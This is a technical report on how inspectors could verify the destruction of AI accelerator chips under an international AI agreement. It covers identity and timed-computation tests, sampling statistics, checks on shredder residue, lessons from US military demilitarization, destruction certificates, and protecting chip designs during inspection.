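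Inspectors can identify a chip without trusting its maker by using the small manufacturing differences that make each die unique. When fast on-chip memory powers up, for example, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern over thousands of cells serves as a fingerprint of the die. Inspectors need an earlier fingerprint to compare it with, and no such records exist for most chips already sold. They could record fingerprints when the host first brings its accelerators into declared sites. A match at the shredder would then show that the die is the one they registered. The host could still defeat the check if inspectors received the pattern through the host's own software, which could replay a stored copy. The die's fingerprint also can't be used to verify the memory stacks beside it.

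Neither identity check proves that the accelerator can still do useful work, and the data a chip reports about itself is poor evidence. The H100 has built-in counters that track calculations, memory accesses and power. Ansari rates them as the weakest option for metering chips against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can reach them.

A timed computation is stronger evidence because the result is hard to fake without the hardware. The computation would have to test memory and speed separately.

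To check the memory, the inspector's equipment fills nearly all of an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data. It then sends a fresh random number and requests a checksum that depends on that number and on every byte of the data. The H100 can read its memory at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one pass takes about 24 milliseconds. If one stack is missing, 16 gigabytes of the data must be stored elsewhere, and fetching them through the module's ordinary connection, at about 64 gigabytes a second, takes 250 milliseconds. A deadline of 50 milliseconds would therefore reveal the missing stack.

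To test the accelerator's speed, the inspector can have it multiply two large matrices (tables) of whole numbers, *A* and *B*. If each has *n* rows and *n* columns, the multiplication takes about 2*n*³ operations. For *n* = 100,000, that is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. At peak speed for small whole numbers, an H100 could finish in about one second, while an H20 would need nearly seven. The inspector could set a deadline of three seconds, because chips rarely reach their peak speed.

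The inspector doesn't need an accelerator to check the answer *C*. After receiving it, the inspector picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares

*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*

If *C* is correct, the two columns are equal. If *C* is wrong anywhere, they match at most half the time, so a wrong answer would pass comparisons using 20 different columns less than once in 900,000 tries. Each comparison takes about 6*n*² operations. All 20 take about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, some 1,700 times fewer than the multiplication, and an ordinary server can do them.

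A host could cheat on a timed computation by running it on other hardware. A single hidden B200 could do the work of two H100s, so inspectors should test a whole batch at once, on their own test bench, with no outside connections. They should also measure power draw, because a module computing at full speed draws hundreds of watts, while one that only relays messages draws very little unless the host has put a heater inside to mimic the load. No one seems to have published a trial of such a test on accelerators awaiting destruction, so the deadlines here are estimates from published peak speeds.

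The function test matters more than the identity test for limiting computing power. If a host destroys a working H100 other than the one it declared, it still has one fewer H100. Identity tests mainly keep the register accurate and catch swaps between checks.

| Check | Exposes a replica | Exposes a failed package | Exposes a cheaper model | Exposes missing HBM | Possible on a dead chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
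| Serial number | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weight and dimensions | If it is crude | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| X-ray image | Usually | No | If the layout differs | Usually | Yes |
| Secret key | Yes, unless the host relays or copies the key | If the signing circuit failed | Yes, with makers' records | No | No |
| Manufacturing fingerprint | Yes, if an earlier record exists | If it isn't the registered die | Yes, if an earlier record exists | No | Rarely |
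| Timed computation | Yes, if the bench is isolated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Chips too broken to respond

The most informative checks need a working chip, so a host with something to hide would want inspectors to believe that many of its chips are broken. Under the MIRI draft, declaring a chip broken does not by itself help the host, because the chip stays on the register. The host gains if inspectors accept a piece of scrap in place of a working accelerator.

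If the fault may be on the module, inspectors could connect their own power supply or ask a repairer to replace the failed part. The chip only has to run long enough to sign a random number. Inspectors should X-ray every chip that still doesn't respond, not just a sample. An X-ray would at least confirm that the host is giving up a real die and real memory stacks.

Factory rejects would still pass. When an agreement calls for a percentage cut, one way to make submitting them pointless is to give no credit for dead chips. Suppose a host has registered 100,000 accelerators, 5,000 of them dead, and has promised to destroy half. If dead chips count, it can destroy those 5,000 and 45,000 working ones, leaving 50,000 working. If they don't count, it has to destroy half of the 95,000 working ones, leaving 47,500. The host also shreds the dead ones, but only to clear them from the register.

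This rule doesn't help when the host claims that a working accelerator has died and offers a reject in its place. Fingerprints taken at registration would help if any part of the die still responded. Otherwise, the annex could require the missing accelerator to stay on the register until the host destroyed a working one of the same model. That would be hard on an honest host after a fire, so the parties might allow a small number of exceptions each year.

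Inspectors can also check the failure rate. If 5% of accelerators normally fail before retirement, a batch of 1,000 should contain about 50 failed ones, and most batches should fall within 14 of that. A batch with 80 would deserve a closer look, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because failures come in groups. For example, one leaking cooling pipe can ruin a whole rack.

### How many chips to test

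Testing every accelerator would be safest, but inspectors can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose that a lot contains *N* chips, of which *d* are dummies, and that the inspectors test *n* of them. Each dummy has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample and 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping it. The chance that all of them escape is therefore about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

To find at least one dummy with a probability of 95%, the inspectors need to bring this down to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

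*n* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*d*))

The formula treats the dummies' escapes as independent. In fact, each dummy that escapes leaves slightly less room outside the sample for the others, so the true number is a little smaller. For a lot of 100,000 the formula gives these figures:

| Dummies in the lot | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 459 |
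| 100 (0.1%) | about 2,950 | about 4,500 |
| 10 (0.01%) | about 25,900 | about 36,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

The number of tests needed depends mostly on the share of dummies and very little on the size of the lot. For a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, the number is about 3 divided by that share. If 1% of the chips are dummies, about 300 tests are needed, whether the lot has 100,000 chips or a million.

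The parties therefore have to decide whether they care about the share of chips a host could keep or the number. A host that keeps 1% of a million H100s has 10,000 of them, enough for a serious data centre. If the other side can accept at most 1,000, the relevant share is 0.1% and the inspectors need about 3,000 tests. Even 100 H100s are more than six times the size of the smallest group that the MIRI draft requires countries to declare. Lowering the limit to ten means testing a quarter of the lot, and at that point it may be simpler to test everything.

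Small lots need more tests for their size. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 dummies among 1,000 chips, inspectors must test 259 chips, or 25,900 across 100 such lots. If they only need that confidence for the whole stock of 100,000, three tests per lot are enough, because 300 tests spread across the lots give about the same protection as 299 taken at once. But the host may have shredded many lots before the inspectors find the first dummy.

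### When the sampling assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the inspectors choose at random and that the test never makes a mistake. Both assumptions will fail to some extent.

If the host can influence which chips are tested, the sampling calculation is worthless. A host that steers inspectors away from one aisle of a warehouse can put its dummies there, and testing elsewhere will not find them. The alleged control over auditors' access in the Super Micro case would have had this effect. Random selection is nearly as bad if the host learns the selection in advance, since it can put real accelerators in the chosen places overnight. The lot should be closed and numbered before anyone knows which numbers will be chosen, and the inspectors should collect the chips themselves. To prevent disputes about whether the selection was random, each side could write down a secret number beforehand.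 They would then reveal the numbers together, and the sum would determine the sample.

Testing every accelerator in a few servers is a less obvious mistake. Suppose that 1,000 dummies fill 125 of a host's 12,500 eight-GPU servers. An inspector who tests all the accelerators in 38 random servers does 304 tests but has only about a 32% chance of picking even one server with dummies. Testing one accelerator in each of about 300 random servers brings the chance back to 95%.

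Inspectors can make up for a test that misses some dummies by testing more chips, as long as the misses are random. If the test catches a dummy 80% of the time, 374 tests are about as likely to find one as 299 tests that never miss. But misses are unlikely to be random, because a host would build all of its dummies the same way. If there is a 10% chance that the host has found a method that always fools the test, inspectors can't be more than 90% sure of catching the host even if they test every chip. Moved labels are the extreme case, since a check on labels alone would have passed every relabelled server. Adding a different type of test helps more than repeating the first many times, so inspectors should also X-ray some of the accelerators that pass the timed computation.

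Some genuine accelerators will also fail the test. If 1% fail because of a loose connection or a worn part, a sample of 299 will contain at least one failure about 95% of the time, even when there are no dummies. If an annex classed any failure as cheating, nearly every host would be accused. A failed chip should instead go through the checks for dead chips. Only a missing die, a missing memory stack or a wrong identity should stop the work and lead to tests on the whole lot.

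### From the test bench to the machine

An accelerator that has passed every test is the most worth stealing, because the inspectors have confirmed that it works. If it then spends a night in the host's storeroom, the host could swap it for a fake, so the tests would show only that the host had a real accelerator the day before.

The safest arrangement is to have the test bench and the shredder in the same room. After the test, a worker removes the heat sink and any batteries in front of the inspectors and puts the module straight into the shredder. The number of modules that leave the bench should equal the number that enter the shredder. Weighing the output can reveal missing material, but only after an accelerator has been taken.

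When inspectors test only a sample, they also have to protect the chips that they didn't test. They can do this by choosing at the last moment. Every module comes down the same line, and as each one reaches the end, the inspectors' equipment decides at random whether to send it to the bench, with a chance of 0.3%. Out of 100,000 modules, about 300 go to the bench. If 1,000 of the modules are dummies, the chance that none of them gets picked is

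0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%

which is the same protection as before. The host can't swap modules after the choice, because there is no time between the choice and the machine. Modules should reach this point with their heat sinks on, so that they can still run the test.

A large stock of chips can't be tested and destroyed in one day or one room. A host might want to test its accelerators in their own racks, where thousands can run at once, and then ship them to the shredder over several weeks. Inspectors would have to use sealed containers and cameras to make sure that the chips shredded are the ones that were tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a similar approach for chips in use, in which inspectors count the chips once and then install cameras to make sure that none leave. The cameras should belong to the inspectors, who need to see the footage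 before signing the destruction certificate. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, the footage became evidence for prosecutors.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections do, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. This approach suits accelerators in transit well. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a container, but if inspectors find a broken seal, they can retest everything inside, which takes a few minutes per batch. A thief might cut through the container's wall and leave the seal intact, so inspectors should also check the walls and retest the contents of a few containers with intact seals.

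People who handle the chips may also report a swap. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their independent ways to verify an agreement, and note that whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Ten accelerators could disappear with the help of one driver, but replacing thousands with replicas requires many more people, any of whom could report it, to build, move and relabel the replicas.

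## Checking the scrap and certifying the result

Once the machine has run, inspectors can weigh, sieve and analyse the residue. From these checks they can tell well whether the machine cut everything small enough, and fairly well whether someone removed a lot of material along the way. They can't tell well how many working accelerators went in, because a fragment of a working processor looks the same as a fragment of a factory reject.

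The US military's rules for destroying its own equipment similarly limit reliance on residue as proof. The Department of Defense's *Defense Demilitarization* (2022) requires a government official to witness the destruction. The official may inspect the residue instead only if nobody can witness the destruction and the chain of custody is unbroken.

### One batch by weight

Suppose workers remove the heat sinks from 1,000 H100 modules and feed the modules into a disintegrator with a 2 mm screen. To predict what should come out, inspectors need to know what a module is made of. *Towards Green AI* (2024) gives the board's size as about 16 by 8 centimetres, but it estimated the H100's carbon footprint without access to a parts list. The figures here are therefore round assumptions, which the parties would have to replace by taking genuine modules apart.

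We assume each module weighs 500 grams without its heat sink, including 50 grams for the package. The processor die weighs 1.5 grams, and the five HBM stacks together weigh 1 gram. The module also contains 100 grams of copper and 0.1 grams of gold.

The batch weighs 500 kilograms going in. Less comes out, because some dust escapes or sticks inside the machine. Suppose that honest trial runs lose 5 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 1.5 kilograms. If the weighings before and after each add an error of 0.2 kilograms, the combined standard deviation is

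√(1.5² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.5 kg

Inspectors could raise an alarm whenever a batch loses 2.5 kilograms more than the average. A batch with nothing stolen would set it off by chance about one time in 20. A thief would have to take about 5 kilograms, the weight of 10 whole modules or 100 bare packages, for the alarm to go off 95% of the time.

The parts that matter most are too light for this check to reliably detect their loss. The 5,000 HBM stacks in the batch together weigh 1 kilogram. If all of them disappeared, the alarm would go off only about 16% of the time, and if all the processor dies disappeared too, it would go off only half the time.

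Better scales would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the dust. Inspectors could instead weigh the dust filters and vacuum out the machine between batches. If that reduced the scatter in losses to 0.3 kilograms, they could lower the alarm threshold enough that three missing modules would usually trigger it. Even then, the loss of all the HBM stacks would go unnoticed about one time in five.

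Inspectors can detect small thefts by adding up the losses over many batches. Someone who takes one module from each of 100 batches removes 50 kilograms in total, while random scatter over those batches comes to only about 15 kilograms, so the total would reveal the theft about 95% of the time. But this works only if inspectors know the normal loss accurately. If the host ran the trials and made the normal loss look like 1.1% instead of 1%, it could hide the theft of one module per batch for as long as the plant operated. A host could also defeat weighing by adding 500 grams of ordinary scrap for every module it took out.

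### Sieving and chemical analysis

With only half a tonne of residue, inspectors can pass all of it over their own second sieve, which would catch any whole HBM stack. Sieving only a sample is a much weaker check. If inspectors sieve a tenth of the residue, the batch must contain 29 whole stacks for them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they sieve a hundredth, it must contain about 300, or 6% of all the stacks.

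Both figures assume that the residue is well mixed, but fragments separate by size and density when a container shakes, so a scoop from the top may miss the pieces that matter. Inspectors should take samples from the stream as it falls out of the machine. A sieve doesn't limit the length of the fragments, but a sample is enough to measure it.

Inspectors can also count die corners. Chip factories cut dies apart in straight lines, so a fragment with two clean edges that meet at a right angle probably came from a corner. A thousand processor dies have 4,000 corners, so a tenth of the residue should contain about 400. Chance can easily move that count by 20 either way, so about 150 dies would have to be missing for this check to detect the loss 95% of the time. The real number would be higher because the knives crush some corners beyond recognition.

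Chemical analysis is even less precise. A laboratory analyses a few grams of powder and scales the result up to half a tonne, so a small sampling error becomes a large error in the total. Suppose the standard deviation is 3% for copper, 5% for gold and 10% for the silicon in the chips. Silicon is difficult to measure because the glass fibre in the boards is also about a quarter silicon by weight. If each board contains 50 grams of glass fibre, the fibre holds over 12 grams of silicon, compared with about 3 grams in the dies, stacks and interposer. The laboratory would therefore have to measure only crystalline silicon, the form used in chips.

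| Check on a batch of 1,000 modules | Loss it finds 95% of the time | What a host could add to hide the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | 10 modules, or 100 bare packages | Any scrap of the same weight |
| Copper analysis | 100 modules | Old circuit boards |
| Gold analysis | 165 modules | Gold-plated connectors |
| Crystalline silicon analysis | 330 packages | Scrap wafers |
| Die corners in a tenth of the residue | 150 processor dies | Rejected dies |

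Even a perfect laboratory couldn't solve the problem in the last column, because the metals come mostly from the ordinary parts of an accelerator. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) reports that the heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all of the metal depletion caused by making an A100. A replica with a real board would therefore contain roughly the right metals. Silicon is more closely tied to the valuable parts, but some of it does no computing. The GPU package modelled in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) includes dummy silicon that only stiffens the package and spreads heat.

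The materials are also cheap. At $31,000 per accelerator, the batch would cost $31 million to replace, while the 100 grams of gold in it are worth tens of thousands of dollars at most. A host could easily afford to add the right amount of each material. Inspectors therefore have to identify the accelerators before they are shredded, and use the residue to check the shredder and its operators.

### How parts escape from the plant

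A jam gives someone a reason to open the shredder and remove whatever is stuck, which may include packages the knives have barely touched. Inspectors should lock the machine so that nobody can open it without them, and they should watch everything removed go back in.

Worn knives and torn screens accidentally let larger pieces through. Besides measuring the screen, inspectors could add 300 marked silicon blanks to a batch, each the size of an HBM stack and mounted in a scrap package. If none came out whole, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such blanks survive. The parties would need to run a trial to confirm that the blanks break like real stacks.

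Some operators may remove the screen to work faster or to let memory stacks through during one shift. The inspectors should own the screen, fit it themselves and seal it in place. A second pass through another machine adds protection only if that machine has a finer screen, because a loose stack that has fallen through 20 mm holes once will fall through them again.

If a plant shreds in stages, the coarse output of the first machine is the most tempting material to divert, because it may contain whole stacks that have already come off the boards. A covered conveyor can carry it directly to the next machine. If the machines are in different buildings, inspectors have to seal the containers and weigh them before and after the trip. They have to do the same when the residue goes to the smelter. They could also mix a small amount of a rare element into each batch and test for it before smelting.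 To swap the residue undetected, the host would then have to find out which element the inspectors had used and how much.

Mixing batches spreads any surviving stacks through more scrap, which makes them more expensive to find. But it prevents inspectors from tracing an oversized piece to the shift that produced it, so they should mix batches only after each has passed its checks.

An employee could carry 100 HBM stacks out in a pocket. They would weigh 20 grams, far too little to show up in the mass balance. Each stack might be worth $1,500 to a state with idle processor dies, which would make the 100 worth $150,000. Searches at the exit and work clothes without pockets would help. It would be better still if the machine emptied into a sealed container and nobody could reach a loose package unaccompanied.

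### How the US military destroys surplus equipment

The Department of Defense calls the destruction of its surplus weapons demilitarization, and it gives every item a code that determines how much of it workers must destroy. Code D requires them to destroy the whole item so that nobody can repair it or learn its design. Code C requires them to remove or destroy only certain "key points". Code E is for items that need a particular method, such as melting, or a particular fragment size, such as the manual's example of 1 millimetre. An accelerator would fit code E best, with its dies and HBM stacks as the key points.

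Under the manual, workers must reduce a code D item to scrap if nobody available has the technical knowledge to judge how much destruction it needs. An industrial shredder is the preferred method for large quantities. Fire alone may not be enough, so workers must inspect burnt items and burn them again if necessary.

The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) gives more exact instructions for each type of equipment. Workers who crush a mortar tube must flatten it until the inner surfaces touch for 8 inches from the base. Workers who cut up a machine-gun barrel must make at least three cuts, one of them through the chamber, where the cartridge sits. Anyone can check that these requirements were met with just a ruler. An annex on accelerators could be as specific, for instance by requiring that no fragment contain more than a quarter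 of an HBM stack.

Two people sign the certificate for each job. The certifier carries out or witnesses the destruction and may work for a contractor. The verifier must be a government employee and a US citizen, generally one level more senior. Signing a false certificate is a felony.

This arrangement protects a government from careless or dishonest staff. It protects less well against a government that wants to cheat, because the two people who sign answer to the same authorities, and no host is likely to prosecute officials for helping it keep accelerators. Under an agreement, the host's operator could still be the certifier, but the other party would have to supply the verifier.

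### The F-14 and Iran

The US shredded its retired F-14 fighter jets for much the same reason that accelerators would be shredded under an AI agreement. Iran had bought F-14s in the 1970s, when it was an American ally. After the US Navy retired its own in 2006, Iran was the only country still flying them, and it needed spare parts that it couldn't legally buy.

Some of those parts were for sale in the US. Investigators for GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, posed as private citizens and bought 12 F-14 microcircuits from the Pentagon's surplus contractor, according to GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006). In about seven months, at least 79 buyers obtained 2,669 sensitive military items from the same contractor. Body armour plates reached the public because someone had put them in a lot of items that didn't need destroying. Other investigators talked their way into two warehouses, where staff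 helped them load a van with equipment worth about $1.1 million.

The Pentagon had planned to destroy only the parts unique to the F-14 and sell thousands of others. According to CBS News' *Shredding F-14s To Keep Parts From Iran*, it suspended all sales of F-14 parts after the Associated Press reported that buyers for Iran and other countries were exploiting gaps in the system. It then paid a contractor about $900,000 to destroy 23 jets, or $39,000 each. Machines tore each jet apart within a working day, and people searched the scraps for anything useful. The landing gear was too tough for the shears and the shredder, so workers cut it with torches.

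The contractor aimed for pieces 2 feet square. That may be small enough when destroying an aircraft, but more than 20 H100 boards would fit side by side in that area.

HeraldNet's *F-14s torn apart to deny Iran parts* (2007) reported that security experts called shredding F-14s more symbolic than practical. Iran kept some of its own F-14s for so long that in March 2026 it was still unclear whether Israeli strikes had destroyed the last of them (Michigan Public, 2026). The shredding closed off one source of parts, but Iran also had a smuggling network, and nobody knows how many more jets it would have kept flying with American spares.

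The most useful lesson for accelerators is the Pentagon's decision to destroy everything instead of sorting dangerous parts from harmless ones, which had created many chances for error. An inspectorate that authorised the salvage of some accelerator parts would face the same sorting problem, so it should limit salvage to parts that nobody could confuse with a chip package, such as heat sinks and power supplies.

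### Signed certificates for things that still existed

Auditors have found false entries on the military's destruction certificates. At a large disposal site in Kuwait, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DOD Needs to Improve the Management and Oversight of Operations* (2011) identified 34 items that staff had wrongly certified or verified as destroyed over about three months. Seven of them, including three radio beacons, had gone to military units. Staff had twice certified the same 26 microcircuits as destroyed, on 8 and 14 December 2009. No government official had signed the certificate for the remaining item, an antenna part, and the person who certified its destruction was the one who had originally received it.

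The auditors chose which records to examine, so the 34 items don't give an error rate, but they show how the errors arose. If nobody claimed an item for reuse within 42 days, a computer printed a certificate with the quantity already filled in, and it could print more copies as reminders. One such certificate listed 30 pieces of infrared equipment. The site then issued three of the pieces to a service member, and two people signed for the destruction of all 30. The site took in about 1.8 million items a year that would need some form of demilitarization unless someone reused them, and one official oversaw the torch-cutting area.

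A later audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Logistics Agency Disposition Services Needs to Improve Demilitarization Program Self-Assessment Evaluations* (2016), was more positive and describes good controls at two US sites. A contractor in Arizona generally destroyed equipment on the day it arrived and kept a camera on anything left overnight. At a site in New York, a government representative tracked every item through the process. The contractor there shredded metal a second time, to pieces no larger than 4 inches square, though a piece that size could still contain an entire H100 package.

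The auditors checked the paperwork for 60 of the Arizona site's 58,585 disposal transactions and found both signatures on each. They hadn't picked the 60 at random, and even if they had, up to 5% of all the transactions could have been faulty. The military's checks on itself were less reliable. The auditors found problems in 31 of the 136 self-assessments they reviewed. In one, staff reported that all ten computers in a sample had the right disposal papers, but they could produce papers for only one.

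These were mostly careless mistakes by people who had little to gain from them. A host under an AI agreement could gain a great deal from such mistakes, so its own reports that the process is working should count for very little. The Kuwait errors also suggest that staff should fill in the quantity from a count at the machine, and that the person who receives the accelerators shouldn't certify their destruction. Because accelerators have serial numbers, the inspectorate's database can also reject a second certificate for the same accelerator.

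### What the certificate should record

The MIRI draft leaves the certificate's contents to the missing annex, but other parts of Article V provide some of the information needed for it. The register that Scher and colleagues drafted lists serial numbers and the connections between chips, and the inspectorate may require chain-of-custody records for transfers.

The US military's sample form is a reasonable starting point. It has spaces for the quantity, a description of the items, the procedure that workers followed and the two signatures. It has none for weights, fragment sizes or where the residue went. A certificate for accelerators would need more:

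| Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Model and serial numbers of every module and package | Two certificates for one accelerator, or confusion between packages and dies |
| Whether each accelerator worked, and how inspectors tested it | Dead chips or replicas in place of working ones |
| Seal numbers and times between the test and the machine | Swaps after the test |
| Parts removed beforehand, and who authorised any reuse | Salvage disguised as dismantling |
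| Machine, approved method, and size and shape of the screen's holes | A worn, missing or unsuitable screen |
| Number of modules fed in, and every stop or jam | Removal during the process |
| Weight in, weight out and dust collected | Missing material |
| Sieve results and the largest fragment found | Whole stacks in the residue |
| Where the residue went, its weight on arrival and when it was smelted | Diversion after shredding |
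| Discrepancies, and how the parties resolved them | Errors that someone corrects without telling the other side |
| Dated signatures from the host's operator and an inspector | A host that certifies its own work |

The entries on fragments should contain measurements rather than photographs, because a large fragment can reveal part of a chip's design.

Shredding and smelting may be weeks apart, so the certificate should remain provisional until the residue is melted. Until then, the accelerators would stay on the register as working chips. If the residue went missing on the way to the smelter, the host would get no credit for the batch.

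Inspectors can then compare the certificates with each update of the register. Suppose a country registers 100,000 accelerators in January, inspectors sign certificates for 5,000 of them, and no others arrive or leave. The April register should contain exactly the other 95,000 serial numbers. If a serial number from January is on neither the April register nor a certificate, an accelerator is missing. If it is on both, either the register is wrong or two people have certified the destruction of an accelerator that still exists.

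## Witnessing destruction without revealing chip designs or data

To sign a destruction certificate, inspectors have to test accelerators, look inside some of them and examine what comes out of the shredder. Even an honest host may object, because the inspectors work for a rival that might want to copy the host's chips, read its data or break into the accelerators it keeps.

### What a host has to protect

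The design of an H100 is hardly secret, because anyone who can get one for about $31,000 can examine it in a laboratory. TechInsights has already dissected a memory stack from a newer Nvidia product. An inspector who took a fragment of an H100 would learn nothing that a rival government couldn't learn more easily from a whole one.

Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them, so a competitor might never get hold of one. Huawei's Ascend chips are easier to obtain because Huawei sells them. A determined government could probably get a few, but it would learn much more from ten thousand. A rival could estimate the factory's defect rate by counting the disabled blocks on a large number of dies. China would presumably rather not share that information with countries that restrict its access to chipmaking equipment.

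Details of the manufacturing process, such as the materials and the shape of the transistors, usually belong to the factory's owner. A host that destroys a chip it designed in-house in front of inspectors may therefore expose its supplier's secrets along with its own.

An accelerator can also contain firmware, security keys, users' data and the weights of an AI model (the numbers the model learned in training). The 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 can hold a model with 40 billion weights at two bytes per weight.

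### What remains after the power goes off

HBM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away so quickly that the chip has to refresh it many times a second. But in 2008, researchers led by a group at Princeton University showed that ordinary computer memory kept its contents for several seconds without power at room temperature. When they cooled it to −50 °C, more than 99% of the bits survived for ten minutes.

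Inspectors could hardly repeat this on an accelerator that had travelled to the plant by truck. They would have to chill it within seconds of the host unplugging it, then read memory stacks that they couldn't simply plug into another computer. The NSA requires an hour without power, which is ample time for the memory to lose its data. The timed memory test also overwrites nearly all of the HBM with random data, so an accelerator that has passed it has little data left to steal.

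Flash memory keeps its contents for years without power. Server makers publish "statements of volatility", which list the memory chips in a machine and whether each one keeps data without power. Most of the data will be on the server's storage drives. The host can remove and destroy these drives itself, because inspectors have no reason to see them under an agreement about accelerators.

The accelerator module usually has its own small flash chip for firmware, which is easy to overlook. The die inside the chip may be only 2 or 3 mm across, so it could fall through a 2 mm screen nearly whole. The host should remove this chip and grind it separately, but only after the last test, because the accelerator can't start without its firmware.

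Fuses and antifuses are permanent, and a laboratory can sometimes read them from a dead chip. In January 2025 Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers, announced the results of a contest to extract a secret from its RP2350 chip. The security firm IOActive had read bits from the chip's antifuses with a focused ion beam. This shows that cutting the power doesn't protect data stored this way, though it doesn't show that anyone could do the same to an accelerator, because the RP2350 is a cheap controller with much larger features than an H100.

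A stolen key matters more when more chips share it. If each accelerator has its own identity key, the manufacturer can revoke the certificates of the destroyed ones, so a thief who recovers a key can't use it to impersonate anything. A key that decrypts firmware for a whole product line would also work on the accelerators the host keeps. A host whose chips share keys therefore has a good reason to ask for finer grinding, even if the chip is widely sold.

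### How laboratories read a chip's layout

The established method of reverse engineering a chip uses an electron microscope and destroys the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering, describes the process. Technicians dissolve the package with acid or mill off its lid. They often cut through one sample to measure the thickness of each layer, then strip another layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or ion beams. The microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, stacks the layers, and identifies the wires and transistors. The result is a netlist, which describes the chip's logic gates and the connections between them.

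The surface has to stay flat, a speck of dust can hide a wire, and polishing slightly too far ruins the layer underneath, so perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Most of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues found cover chips from the 180-nanometre to the 28-nanometre generation. Only four cover the 22-nanometre generation or newer, and the H100 is several generations newer than 22 nanometres.

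These papers are a poor guide to what a state can do. Equipment for preparing and imaging samples costs millions of dollars, and the methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain checks, whose results seldom appear in journals. A host should assume that an intelligence agency can read newer chips than the published research covers.

Imaging a fragment isn't the main obstacle. With pixels 5 nanometres wide, one layer of a 2 mm square fragment needs 160 billion pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would image that layer in about four and a half hours, and 20 layers in less than four days. These settings are assumed, and preparing the layers would probably take much longer, but a government could easily spend the time needed.

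X-rays can image a chip in three dimensions without stripping away its layers, and their resolution has improved. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography*, a 2022 paper on speeding up such scans, cites earlier work that imaged a 22-nanometre chip at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 2,000 scans of a 16-nanometre chip, which an earlier analysis had imaged at 19 nanometres. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland then reached 4 nanometres. The scan took 40 hours at a synchrotron, a building-sized X-ray source, though an upgrade could in theory cut this to one hour.

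The equipment recorded about 14,000 points a second, each roughly a 4-nanometre cube, so 40 hours of scanning covered only about 130 cubic micrometres. If the circuits on a 2 mm fragment are 5 micrometres deep, they fill 20 million cubic micrometres. Scanning them at the same rate would take about 700 years, or 18 years at the speed hoped for after the upgrade. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledge that such methods are still too slow to inspect chips on a large scale.

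Laboratory X-ray machines are more accessible but resolve less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for the previous detector. At that speed, imaging the 2 mm fragment would take 19 years, and the chip in that test had far larger features than an H100.

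### What a fragment could give away

A 2 mm square fragment of an H100's processor die can't work, but someone could still study it. Having many fragments makes this easier, and a thousand H100s yield about 204,000, all from copies of the same design. The knives cut each die in different places, so a circuit missing from one fragment is probably intact on another. An analyst could choose the flattest and cleanest pieces and match them where they overlap, as software does when it joins microscope images.

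Mixing the residue is therefore no protection, because any H100 will do for someone who wants the layout.

| Width of fragment | Transistors in it | What a laboratory might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 390 million | Much of a computing block |
| 0.5 mm | 25 million | Whole arithmetic units and sections of on-chip memory |
| 0.1 mm | 980,000 | Small circuits |
| 0.01 mm | 9,800 | A couple of thousand logic gates, and the manufacturing process |

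The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody seems to have published an attempt to reconstruct a design from shredded chips. Torn edges and smeared copper would spoil many fragments. But finer grinding clearly adds less and less protection for the manufacturing process, because even fine powder contains grains large enough to show a cross-section of a few transistors, which reveals the materials and layer thicknesses.

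The 2 mm screen that prevents salvage is enough for a chip on open sale. If the design is secret, grinding the residue to 0.1 mm or less would make reconstruction very laborious. To protect the manufacturing process as well, the host has to keep every grain away from the inspectors until a furnace has melted it.

### Checks that reveal more than they should

To tell a genuine accelerator from a good replica, inspectors must learn something about the genuine one. The openness that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure, a general problem that Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. For some of the agreements they examine, no political obstacle is greater than this tradeoff. The checks that inspectors might use on accelerators differ widely in how much they reveal.

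| Check | What inspectors could learn about a secret design | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching closed modules enter the shredder | Size and connectors | Cover the markings |
| Weighing | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Timed computation | Speed and memory size | Little to hide if the register lists both |
| Power measurement | Efficiency | Show only whether power exceeds an agreed level |
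| X-ray image | Positions of dies, bumps and memory connections | Show only pass or fail |
| Handling the residue | Layout and manufacturing process | Let no sample leave the plant |

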